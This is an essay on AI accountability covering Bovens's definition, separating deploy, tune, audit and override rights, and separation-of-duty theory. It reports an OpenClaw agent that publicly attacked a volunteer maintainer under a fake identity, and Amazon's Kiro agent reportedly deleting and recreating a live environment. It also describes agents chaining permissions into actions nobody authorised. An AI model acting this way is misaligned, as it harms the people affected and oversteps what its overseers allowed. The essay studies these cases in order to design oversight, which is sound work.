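# Separating the permissions to deploy, tune, audit and override AI systems as a means of accountability

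## Accountability and the four rights over an AI system

An organisation that uses an AI system has to put it into service, adjust it while it runs, inspect what it has done, and occasionally stop it or reverse one of its outputs. One person can hold all four powers, or the organisation can give each to a different person and have the computer block anyone who tries to use a power that is not theirs. The usual argument for dividing the powers is that when something goes wrong, people can see who did what and make that person answer for it. Testing this argument requires a fairly exact definition of accountability.

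### What accountability is

Recent writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a way to tell whether European officials were accountable, because the word had come to cover almost anything good about government. He narrowed the term to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may face consequences. An actor can be a person or a whole organisation. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

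Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a penalty, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" so that an ombudsman still counts as a forum. Ombudsmen investigate complaints against public bodies, but in many countries they cannot punish anyone. Access rights bear on accountability as a mechanism, which Bovens later distinguished in *Two Concepts of Accountability* from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable.

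Accountability is easy to confuse with several related ideas. Transparency gives a forum the information it needs, but published records have no effect until someone with standing examines them. Liability is what a particular legal system makes someone pay or suffer. Moral responsibility depends on factors such as what a person knew and could control, whether or not anyone asks them to explain themselves. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) adds authority, since a person may have the authority to approve an action without the information to judge it, or may have to answer for a process they cannot redesign. This confusion is common, and Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found accountability treated as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability in *LAAF*, their review of 122 studies of applications built on large language models.

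For access rights, the most important distinction is between accountability and control. Control means power over what someone does, and it can work in advance, through orders, money or law. Accountability works mainly after the fact, through explanation and judgement, and Bovens treats it as one form of control. An access right on a computer is a control like a lock on a door, and it holds nobody to account. Dividing access rights therefore cannot create accountability by itself, though at best it gives a forum better evidence and fewer people to question.

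### A fraud score and the problem of many hands

A hypothetical benefits agency runs a model that gives each application a fraud score between 0 and 1. Any application that scores 0.80 or more goes to an investigator, and the agency withholds payment during the investigation. Someone then lowers the threshold to 0.70. An applicant with a score of 0.74, whose claim would have passed under the old threshold, now waits six weeks for her money. She complains to the ombudsman, who asks the agency who made the change and why.

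The ombudsman is the forum, but the actor is much less clear. Candidates include the company that built the model, the manager who approved it, the head of investigations who wanted more cases, and whoever typed the new number. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a decision, and they often leave before its results appear, so an outsider struggles to work out who did what.

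He describes four ways for a forum to cope:

- It can hold the organisation to account as a body, which spares it the search for individuals.
- It can go to the highest official, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates internally.
- It can pick any member and make that person answer for everything, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary morality outside small bodies such as cabinets.
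- It can judge each person by their own contribution, as a medical disciplinary tribunal does.

Bovens thinks judging people individually is morally far more adequate than blaming the top official or the whole group. It also needs the most evidence, which separate access rights could help provide.

AI systems increase the number of people involved in an outcome. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) deals with AI agents, which take actions such as running commands with permissions that someone has given them. Designers, deployers and users all shape what an agent does, and any of them might use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. The paper also cites a suggestion by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues that companies may deliberately spread the work across many firms.

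Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*, arguing that in some set-ups nobody can be the answering party, because no one is able to justify the conduct and bear the consequences. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers assessed this single illustrative case from public documents, so it cannot show how common such set-ups are. They conclude that effort inside a bad set-up is wasted and that the set-up itself has to change. Tying each power over a system to a known person is one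 such change.

### Permissions, roles and a shared account

A permission is an access right that a computer system checks before it carries out an action. When somebody tries to change a threshold, the software checks whether the account that sent the request has permission to do so, then makes the change or refuses. A well-built system also logs the account, the time, and the old and new values.

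Administrators usually group permissions into named roles, such as "investigator" or "fraud analyst", and give each employee the role that fits the job. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means that each person and program gets only the permissions their work requires. An investigator who reads flagged files does not need to change the threshold, so the investigator's role does not include that permission.

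A written policy is a rule that management tells people to follow but that no technical control enforces. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes one for AI called the *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, in which an organisation writes down what each person answers for at each stage of a system's life. The organisation may also have employees sign it. Such a contract can create the duty to explain that Bovens's definition requires, but an employee who has signed it can still enter 0.70. Permissions can prevent that but don't oblige anyone to explain anything, so an agency that wants accountability needs both written policies and permissions.

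Now suppose that all twelve people on the agency's data team log in through one administrator account, which holds every permission. The only relevant line in the log records that "admin" changed the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 at 18:42 on Tuesday. If the line is genuine, the ombudsman can establish when the threshold changed and by how much. Because the applicant scored 0.74, the ombudsman can also establish that her score sent her claim to an investigator only because the threshold had changed.

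The log line does not identify who typed the number, and each of the twelve can point out that eleven others had the same access. The line may also be unreliable evidence, since an account with every permission can often edit the log. Shift rosters might reduce the number of suspects, but they might also just put the blame on whoever stayed late. The ombudsman can still hold the agency or its director to account, which is accountability in Bovens's sense, but this does not hold the person who typed the number to account or clear the other eleven.

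### The four rights

The alternative is to split the administrator's powers into four rights and give each to a different holder.

| Right | Holder | What it lets the holder do | What it must keep from the holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | Deployer | Put the system, or a new version of it, into service, and set the limits for later tuning | Adjusting the system once it runs; editing the logs |
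| Tune | Operator | Change how the running system behaves, within those limits, through its weights, thresholds, filters or system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before any user's message) | Releasing a new version; widening the limits; editing the record of changes |
| Audit | Auditor | Read the records and test the system | Changing either the system or the records |
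| Override | Overrider | Stop the system, replace one of its outputs, or suspend a rule that limits its users | Making a lasting change to the settings; deleting the record of the override |

Tuning deserves its own row because small adjustments can look like routine maintenance. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice of a threshold as an accountability decision and want organisations to record the reason for it. In their example, a checker compares a chatbot's answer to a clinical question against medical guidelines. The guidelines support three of the answer's four claims, so it scores 0.75. That is below the threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a human reviewer. At a threshold of 0.70, it would have passed without review.

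If the agency had separated the four rights before that Tuesday evening, the log line would show one named operator's account, and only an operator's account could have produced it. The deployer's release record would give the range within which operators could move the threshold. If that range were 0.75 to 0.90, the software would have refused 0.70 and the applicant would have received her money. If it were 0.60 to 0.90, the operator would have to justify choosing 0.70, and the deployer would have to justify allowing such a wide range. The auditor could read a record that none of the others could alter. The overrider could have released the applicant's claim on the first day, and if she had asked for that and received no reply, the overrider would have to explain why.

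The log still leaves some questions unanswered. It identifies an account, but a colleague may have used the operator's unlocked computer. It wouldn't show that a manager had phoned to ask for more cases. It also doesn't show whether 0.70 was a bad choice. A lower threshold sends more applications to investigators, which may catch more fraud but will delay more honest people, and the forum has to weigh these effects. If no forum asks for the log, it goes unused.

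Dividing the permissions may also weaken accountability. A single administrator has nobody else to blame, whereas four holders can each blame the other three, so the division builds in the problem of many hands. The best reply is that having many people involved does less harm than not knowing who did what, and separate, logged permissions remove much of that uncertainty. This reply is limited, because it depends on each holder having real influence over the outcome.

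Where that influence is missing, the operator is the most likely to be blamed. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* recalls Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the visible human operator takes the blame for something that others effectively control. An operator who can change a number only within someone else's limits is exposed to this risk.

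Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, raise the same worry about human oversight in general, that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They want organisations to assign overseers explicitly, in at least three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The layers loosely resemble overriding, tuning and auditing, but an auditor as defined in the table can only read and test, not order a change. The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar. The paper supports it with argument and earlier research but does not test the layers.

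### "Operator" and "deployer" in law and industry

Both words have other meanings elsewhere. In the table, the deployer and the operator are people inside an organisation. In the EU's AI Act, the union's general law on AI, the roles mostly belong to organisations. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, has these:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.
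- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.
- An operator is any provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative.

The company that built the fraud model is its provider, the benefits agency is its deployer, and both are operators. If the agency had built the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer. The employee who moved the threshold acts under the agency's authority and is not a separate deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains "operator" as an umbrella term that lets the drafters set common rules for everyone in the chain, while specific duties still depend on the role. According to *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, "users" and "affected persons" fall outside the list of actors, so the applicant is not an actor in the scheme.

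AI companies use these words differently again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "operator" for a business that builds a product on Claude through the programming interface and typically writes the system prompt. The US government report *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (NTIA, 2024) quotes the Center for Data Innovation, which uses "operators" for the parties that deploy algorithms. The center wanted regulators to focus on operators, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most for society. NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, because developers know things about a model that nobody else does, and deployers choose the setting in which it is used and may retrain it.

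### When the EU's high-risk duties begin

The AI Act reserves many of its duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. Some systems qualify because their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain an example very close to the invented agency, in which a system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud and a human case handler then takes over. The Commission counts this system as high-risk despite the human's role, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. The exemption for fraud detection in private lending does not extend to benefits agencies. The final guidelines may differ.

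The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, wrongly gives the date as 2 August 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the harmonised standards.

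A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, the European Union requires its providers and deployers to comply by 2 August 2030. The agency therefore has until that date to comply if its fraud model is running before December 2027 and nobody significantly redesigns it. A model it first puts into service in 2028 has to comply from the start.

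## Dividing the rights among several people

Giving the four rights to four people applies separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Accountants relied on this long before computers existed. In a well-run accounts office, the clerk who receives cheques cannot write off unpaid debts, because a clerk who could do both might pocket a customer's payment and then cancel the debt so that nobody would chase it.

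### From the two-man rule to computer security

Banks and armies call this idea the two-man rule. It entered computer security in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. The paper credits Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a mechanism with two keys is more robust than one with a single key. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

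Their glossary also defines a "principal", the entity to which a computer grants permissions, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". It calls a principal that several people share a "protection group". The benefits agency's administrator account, which twelve people shared, was a protection group.

David Clark and David Wilson adapted separation of duty to business computing in 1987. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes the two mechanisms they considered central to controlling fraud and error. Well-formed transactions let staff change data only through programs that keep the books consistent. Separation of duty addresses whether the books match reality, which no program can check directly.

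Their example is a purchase in four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. Someone who does all four can confirm a delivery that never came and pay an accomplice for it, and the books will still balance.

Clark and Wilson applied the same thinking to system administrators. Whoever certifies a program and decides who can use it is not allowed to run it. This is similar to the division between deployer and operator.

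### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Static separation fixes in advance who may perform which steps. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, describe a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Under a strict static rule, nobody does another group's job. They point out that in real offices an idle purchasing officer will help clear a backlog of invoices and a supervisor will verify a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice she entered herself.

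They therefore propose a form of dynamic separation. A person may perform a step on an item if her job allows that kind of step and she has performed no other step on the same item. Applying this rule requires a history of each item, so in their design every invoice carries a label with a space for each type of step. When someone completes a step, the software writes that person's user ID in the matching space, and it refuses anyone whose ID already appears in another space.

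A release of an AI system could carry the same kind of label. An engineer who deployed version 12 of the fraud model could not tune that version, but she could tune version 11 if a colleague had deployed it.

Static separation can also fail when people's permissions change. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders some goods, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now approve payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, an operator at the agency might lower the threshold, move to the audit team and then review his own change. To prevent this, the agency has to keep a history of who made each change, or settle every open item before it moves anyone.

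The main technical standard for role-based permissions uses the term "dynamic separation of duty" for a weaker rule, which stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues show that this fails to separate duties, because a user can do half the task, log out, log back in under the other role and finish it. They think the feature serves least privilege instead. An organisation that buys software with "dynamic separation" should check which rule the software enforces.

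### Two-person approval

When four people hold the four rights separately, each can still act without asking the others. An operator with the right to tune can enter 0.70 alone, as long as it is within range, and the other three find out afterwards. If the agency wants a second person to agree beforehand, it has to split the right to tune into a right to propose changes and a right to approve them. Banks call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle.

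Nash and Poland describe the Racal-Guardata RGL250, a hand-held device from around 1990 that financial institutions used to authenticate payment instructions. After a clerk typed in the details, one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had to approve the instruction before the device produced an authentication code, which worked like an authorising signature. The device could recognise up to twelve officers, and each day a manager activated one or two from each team, which made it harder for two officers to plan a fraud together.

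The clerks never logged in, but the institutions held each officer responsible for what they approved, including the accuracy of the details the clerk had typed. Several thousand of these devices were in use, and auditors widely accepted them. Logging everyone is therefore not always necessary, provided that a named person has accepted responsibility for the unlogged work.

### The k-of-n rule

Li and colleagues turn static separation into a formal rule. Take a task that needs n permissions, and choose a whole number k from 2 to n. The rule is that no group of fewer than k people may together hold all n permissions. If P(u) stands for the permissions of user u, then for every choice of k − 1 users:

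P(u₁) ∪ P(u₂) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) must not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}

For the four rights, n is 4, and k can be 2, 3 or 4.

| k | What the rule forbids | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | One person holding all four rights | One person holding tune, audit and override, while someone else holds deploy |
| 3 | Two people holding all four rights between them | One person holding two rights, with the other two in separate hands |
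| 4 | Three people holding all four rights between them | Several people holding the same single right |

The rule with k = 2 is weaker than it sounds because it still lets one person hold three of the rights. That person could lower the threshold, audit the change and report that nothing was wrong.

If k = 4 and somebody holds each right, nobody can hold more than one. If one person held two, that person and one holder of each of the other two rights would form a group of at most three people with all four rights, which the rule forbids.

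An agency that can't manage k = 4 can add a separate rule for the pair of rights it worries about most. For tuning and auditing, the rule is the same formula with n = 2 and k = 2, so nobody may hold both. Li and colleagues do this in the purchasing example, where they require at least three people for the four steps and add that nobody may both order goods and authorise payment for them. Applying such a rule to all six pairs of the four rights has the same effect as k = 4.

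The formula assumes that the harmful act needs all n permissions, which doesn't quite fit AI systems because entering a bad threshold needs only one. Applying the rule to the four rights mainly makes it harder to misuse the system and then conceal the misuse. Preventing a bad change still requires limits or two-person approval.

### How hard the rule is to check

Li and colleagues prove that checking such rules is coNP-complete in general. A computer can quickly confirm that a given group breaks a rule, but showing that no such group exists may require an enormous search, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast in every case. The proof uses set covering, the problem of deciding whether a given number of sets can together cover a whole collection, which is known to be hard. Here each person's permissions form a set, and a small group whose permissions cover the whole task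 breaks the rule.

This is manageable in practice with four rights. With k = 2, the software only has to look at each person's permissions once. Even with k = 4, each employee holds one of 16 possible combinations, so a program can check the combinations instead of every group of employees. The problem gets harder as tasks get longer and k gets larger.

A second, more worrying result concerns the common practice of enforcing separation by declaring pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may have both. Checking that nobody does is easy, but checking whether the exclusions achieve the intended separation is coNP-complete too, even in the simplest case, where the exclusions cover pairs of roles and the aim is only to stop one person from holding every permission.

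Making two roles exclusive can fail to separate their permissions, because a person can get the same permission through another role. Suppose an agency rules that no one can be both a "fraud analyst" and an "auditor". A year later, an administrator adds the permission to change thresholds to the "team leader" role. An auditor who is also a team leader can now tune the model, and the software reports no conflict.

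Li and colleagues call their result "quite surprising", and think it casts doubt on a method that the field had used for years without question. They suggest translating the check into a logic problem that existing solvers can handle efficiently in most cases. An organisation needs to repeat the check only when a role's permissions change, not whenever an employee changes jobs. This avoids many checks, since one European bank they mention had about 40,000 users but only 1,300 roles.

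### The argument that separation makes accountability binding

Separation may do more than supply a forum with evidence. The stronger claim is that it makes accountability binding, meaning hard to escape. This claim rests on four premises:

1. The record attributes each act to one person.
2. The person who acted cannot alter the record.
3. A second person has a reason to object to a bad act.
4. Someone imposes consequences on the strength of the record.

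An operator who expects all four premises to hold has good reason to work out how to defend 0.70 before entering it. But each premise can fail, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a lot.

Acts can't be reliably attributed to individuals when people share credentials. Even when every act can be attributed, the record may not show what went wrong. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the bank Santander's AI lab, describes several lending models that each estimate creditworthiness cautiously. Each model lowers an applicant's score when it has little data about them. It passes its own fairness check because it treats applicants with the same score alike. But people with thin credit files score lower even when they are just as creditworthy as other applicants, and the bank as a whole rejects more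 of them.

The log can show who owns every model, yet no owner has to answer for the overall gap. The Santander researchers count this among the cases where people are accountable for each part of a system but nobody is accountable for the whole. Their evidence is a small proof and constructed simulations, not data from a working bank. An organisation could make somebody answerable for overall approval rates, but it would have to do so through a written duty rather than a permission.

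Somebody has to administer the record, so it may not be beyond the actor's reach. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a clever attacker can undo stored traces of tampering. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a system for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, uses a newer technique that makes this harder. The system gives each version of a document a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, author, time and place in the sequence, and chains the fingerprints together. If someone alters an old version, the later fingerprints no longer match.

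The chain detects tampering but doesn't prevent it. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute every fingerprint without being detected, unless another party keeps a copy of the latest one. An unaltered record may also be false, for example if the operator gave "routine maintenance" as the reason for lowering the threshold.

### Opposed incentives at a mortgage bank

The best evidence is for the importance of giving the second person an incentive to object. A colleague who shares the operator's manager and targets may approve everything, and a careless approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

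In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications made to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details, and the bank's software calculated a credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. The officer could approve safer applications alone, but a risk manager made the final decision on those past a sharp risk threshold. Risk managers decided 8,512 of the applications, usually within a day or two and without talking to the applicant.

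The bank paid loan officers according to the volume they lent. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and their colleagues blamed them if too many loans went bad.

Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because the risk managers saw the riskier applications. Loans they had approved defaulted slightly more often than the rest, at 3.18% against 2.81%. Berg avoided this problem in two ways.

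He first used a policy change from May 2009, when the bank lowered the threshold so that some types of application began to need a risk manager's approval. The rules for other types stayed the same. Default rates for the newly affected types dropped suddenly, and their odds of default fell by almost 60% relative to the other types.

He then compared loans on either side of the new threshold. Among loans worth 90% to 100% of the property, those with a rating of 5 didn't need a risk manager, and 4.36% of them defaulted within two years. Those with a rating of 6 were rated riskier and did need one, but only 2.54% defaulted. After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimates that a risk manager's involvement cut the odds of default by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. Both methods therefore put the reduction in default rates at more than half. Loan officers could re-enter data to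 get under the threshold, but the estimate remained large and significant when he used the figures they had entered first.

Berg attributes the result to the opposed incentives of the loan officer and the risk manager. He draws on a theory by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that an organisation makes better decisions when two people argue for opposite causes, as prosecution and defence do in court. In one of his examples, the applicants wanted an old house that clearly needed work, but nobody had budgeted for the work. The risk manager had a reason to notice this cost, which the loan officer had a reason to overlook.

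The results don't fit two other theories, which predicted that risk managers would be useless or harmful. One holds that people put in less effort when they feel controlled, and the other that human judgement does worse than a statistical score. Berg also looked at whether risk managers were simply more experienced, but their involvement helped experienced and inexperienced loan officers about equally. The effect was also no larger for the bank's existing customers, whom a loan officer might have wanted to please.

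I find the incentive explanation plausible, but the design doesn't isolate it.

Every risk manager at the bank had a fixed salary, so it is unknown how well a risk manager paid by volume would have done. Part of the effect may come from having a second person review the decision with the power to refuse, regardless of how that person is paid. The evidence also comes from one bank and from a type of decision whose success is measurable within two years, which is often not true of decisions about AI systems.

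With opposed incentives, someone who is blamed for bad loans and gets no credit for good ones might reject every loan. The bank dealt with this risk through an implicit understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share, and they accepted about 80%. By Berg's rough calculation, the loans they rejected would have defaulted at least four times as often as those they accepted, so rejecting them probably saved the bank money.

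At the benefits agency, the head of investigations wants more cases. If the overrider also reports to that person, the applicant who scored 0.74 is unlikely to get an early release. The agency could instead put the overrider in a department that it judges by how long honest claimants wait, and limit how many cases the overrider may release.

The bank also shows the difficulty with the premise about consequences. When too many loans defaulted, people there blamed risk management rather than the loan officers who had proposed the loans. Separating the two roles had shifted the blame to the people who checked the loans. This may have made the risk managers careful, but it left the loan officers with little to answer for. Management or the law has to decide how to divide blame between the two groups, because no permission system can settle that.

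### Collusion

Two people whose jobs set them against each other can still collude. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argued that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend his model by distinguishing two kinds of collusion. The supervisor can inspect and then misreport what she found, or she can take a payment in advance and not inspect.

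An auditor at the agency could agree not to look, or could look and then file a false report. A record of which files she opened might show that she never looked, but a false report comes to light only if somebody repeats the audit. Bac and Kucuksenel find that an organisation need not guard against deals not to look when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. Reading an automatic log may meet that condition, but testing a model for bias probably doesn't.

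Laboratory experiments give reason to doubt that a second person deters corruption. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play a bribery game for ten rounds. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could return the favour. Doing so cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the "public", through either other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

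In some groups one official decided, and in others two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed, they chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest option won, so either official could block a dishonest choice.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two who each received the full bribe. When the two had to split the bribe, deals still succeeded 42% of the time. If two officials each went along with a deal a quarter of the time, independently of each other, both would do so only about 6% of the time. Schikora concludes from the choices and messages that the pairs were better at working out how to make money over ten rounds, and that the profit motive crowded out concern for others.

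The conditions favoured collusion because both officials gained from the same bribe, the same people stayed together throughout, and nobody could catch or punish them. Berg's loan officers and risk managers, by contrast, had different interests. The two studies suggest that adding a second person helps when their interests differ from the first person's, and may do harm when they are the same. This is a reasonable guess more than an established result, because one is a field study of lending and the other a game with small stakes.

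It may also matter which side the second person is on. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes rule to the briber's side. The rule made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Schikora's game also left out intermediaries, who commonly arrange real corrupt deals (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) and may know the lowest bribe an official will take.

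Changing who works with whom is one defence, and the daily choice of officers on the RGL250 was an early example. But rotation can also lose useful knowledge. Berg's bank always paired the same risk manager with the same loan officer so that the risk manager could learn how far to trust the officer's impressions of an applicant, which constant rotation would have prevented.

### Small organisations

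With k = 4, an organisation needs at least four people, and at least eight if it wants a stand-in for each right. A dynamic rule only stops a person from taking a second role on the same release, so five people who can each do every job are enough to cover one absence. But all five then hold all four permissions, so the separation depends on a correct record of who did what on each release.

Rules that divide rights among several people don't last if they ignore staffing. Nash and Poland give the example of a lunch break, when the only person in the office who can approve an item has already worked on it. If the software blocks the approval, they expect staff to "borrow" a password. They propose letting a colleague who is present redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, like crossing out one signature and adding another. The first person can then approve the item. This keeps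 two real names on the record, although a colleague in a hurry may sign without checking the work.

A three-person team can satisfy k = 3 by giving one person two rights, but each combination has a drawback. Someone who both deploys and tunes sets her own limits, so they no longer restrain her. Someone who both deploys and overrides may be slow to stop a system she chose to release. Berg cites a similar finding from banking, where loan officers were reluctant to report bad news about borrowers they had dealt with in earlier years, and rotating the officers helped. An operator who both tunes and overrides can suspend a rule that blocks a change. The least harmful combination depends on the system, but in every case the auditor should hold no other right.

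With only two people, one can audit and the other can do the rest, which satisfies k = 2 and keeps tuning separate from auditing. Someone working alone can't divide the rights and has to bring in an outside reviewer instead. Accountants call such substitutes compensating controls. They include independent reviews and reports that alert a supervisor to unusual transactions. Most work after the event, so they may catch a bad change but won't block it.

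### Two AI agents with one owner

An engineer could appear to solve the staffing problem by running two AI agents, one that proposes changes to the fraud model and one that approves them, each with its own account and permissions. This arrangement would satisfy the k-of-n rule, because the rule depends only on the number of users and not on whether the same person controls them.

There is a case for counting the agents as two, because Saltzer and Schroeder allowed distinct programs to hold the two keys, and a second program can catch an accident. If the first agent types 0.07 instead of 0.70, the second may well stop it. The second agent helps more when the two tend to make different mistakes. Sulpovar and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under an outdated risk policy because its search returned the old version. A second agent that searched the same store could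 find the same old policy and approve the supplier too.

The second agent adds very little protection against deception or a breach of trust. The engineer can rewrite its instructions, replace it, or rerun it until it approves. The agent has no salary or reputation at stake, so its only reasons to object are ones the engineer gave it and can take away. It also can't bear consequences. Whatever the log records, the forum has only one person to question, and the two agents count as one party for accountability.

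A simple way to fix the formal rule is to count people instead of accounts. Each person's permissions would include those of every agent whose instructions or credentials that person can change. The engineer would then hold both the permission to propose and the permission to approve, which breaks the rule for k = 2. If only a colleague can change the approving agent, the two permissions belong to different people, so the arrangement satisfies the rule and the colleague has to answer for what that agent approves.

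Messages between agents complicate the count. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that individually valid permissions can combine into chains of action that nobody authorised. An agent permitted only to edit a settings file can in effect deploy if it can get another agent to deploy whatever the file contains. The count would have to include what an agent can get others to do, which is much harder to list than what its own account permits.

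Dividing the rights also requires a reliable record of who controls each agent. ContextNest applies separation of duties to the approval of documents that agents use, but leaves for future work how to identify agents, prove who owns them and delegate permissions. Without a record of who controls each agent, an auditor who finds two agents' accounts listed on a change cannot tell whether two people agreed to it or one person approved her own proposal.

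## The right to deploy

The right to deploy is the right to put a version of a system into service. At the benefits agency, it belongs to the person whose command replaces version 12 of the fraud model with version 13 for scoring real applications.

Deploying a model is separate from building, approving and using it. An engineer who builds version 13 produces a file, which affects no applicant until somebody connects it to the live system. A committee approves the model by judging it fit for use, which it can do without access to the live system. An investigator uses the model when she opens an applicant's file because of the model's score. The difference between approving and deploying matters most, because an engineer may still be technically able to release a version that the committee has refused.

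A trial counts as deployment if it affects real people. If the agency tries version 13 on one application in fifty, an applicant wrongly flagged by that version waits just as long for her money as she would under full deployment. Changing the threshold of a version already in service is tuning.

### A deployment gate, step by step

A deployment gate is a set of checks that a version has to pass before the software lets it into service. Version 13 might go through one like this:

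1. The engineers fix the version. They package everything that determines how the model behaves, including its weights, its code, its starting threshold and the range within which operators may move it. The software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the package.
2. Someone who did not build the model tests it. She runs it on old applications whose outcomes the agency knows, and files a report that includes the hash.
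3. A named approver reads the report and accepts or refuses the version under his own account. He may attach a condition, such as releasing it in one office first.
4. The software gives the deployer a credential that works only for the approved hash. When she sends the package to the live system, the system computes the hash again and refuses the package if it differs.
5. The software records the hash, the test report, the approver, the deployer and the time in a log that none of them can edit.

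Without the first step, an engineer could fix what seemed like a small bug after the test, and the approver would have to answer for a model that nobody had tested. The fourth step uses technical controls to enforce the approver's decision, which would otherwise be only a written policy that the deployer could ignore.

The credential should also expire, preferably after one use. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proof by Parakhin that time limits work badly for AI agents because agents act fast. Suppose an agent makes v changes per second with a credential that lasts T seconds, and someone withdraws the agent's permission just after the credential is issued. The agent can still make up to v × T changes. At ten changes a second and a five-minute lifetime, that is 3,000 changes. A credential limited to n uses allows at most n changes at any speed,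 and for a release n can be 1.

An administrator who can switch off the gate in effect holds the right to deploy as well. If the agency's director can order the release of a version that the approver has refused, the gate should require her to do so from her own account, so that the log shows who overruled whom. For any real release, it therefore helps to know who could refuse it and who could overrule the refusal.

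### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In December 2025 something went wrong with AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. An engineer had been working with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The AI was changing an ordinary cloud service rather than being changed itself, but the case still concerns the power to alter what is in service.

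The first public account was *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), in the Financial Times. It cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would have. One senior employee called such outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

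Amazon published a reply disputing much of this. It blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. That safeguard weakens if users approve the prompts out of habit. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

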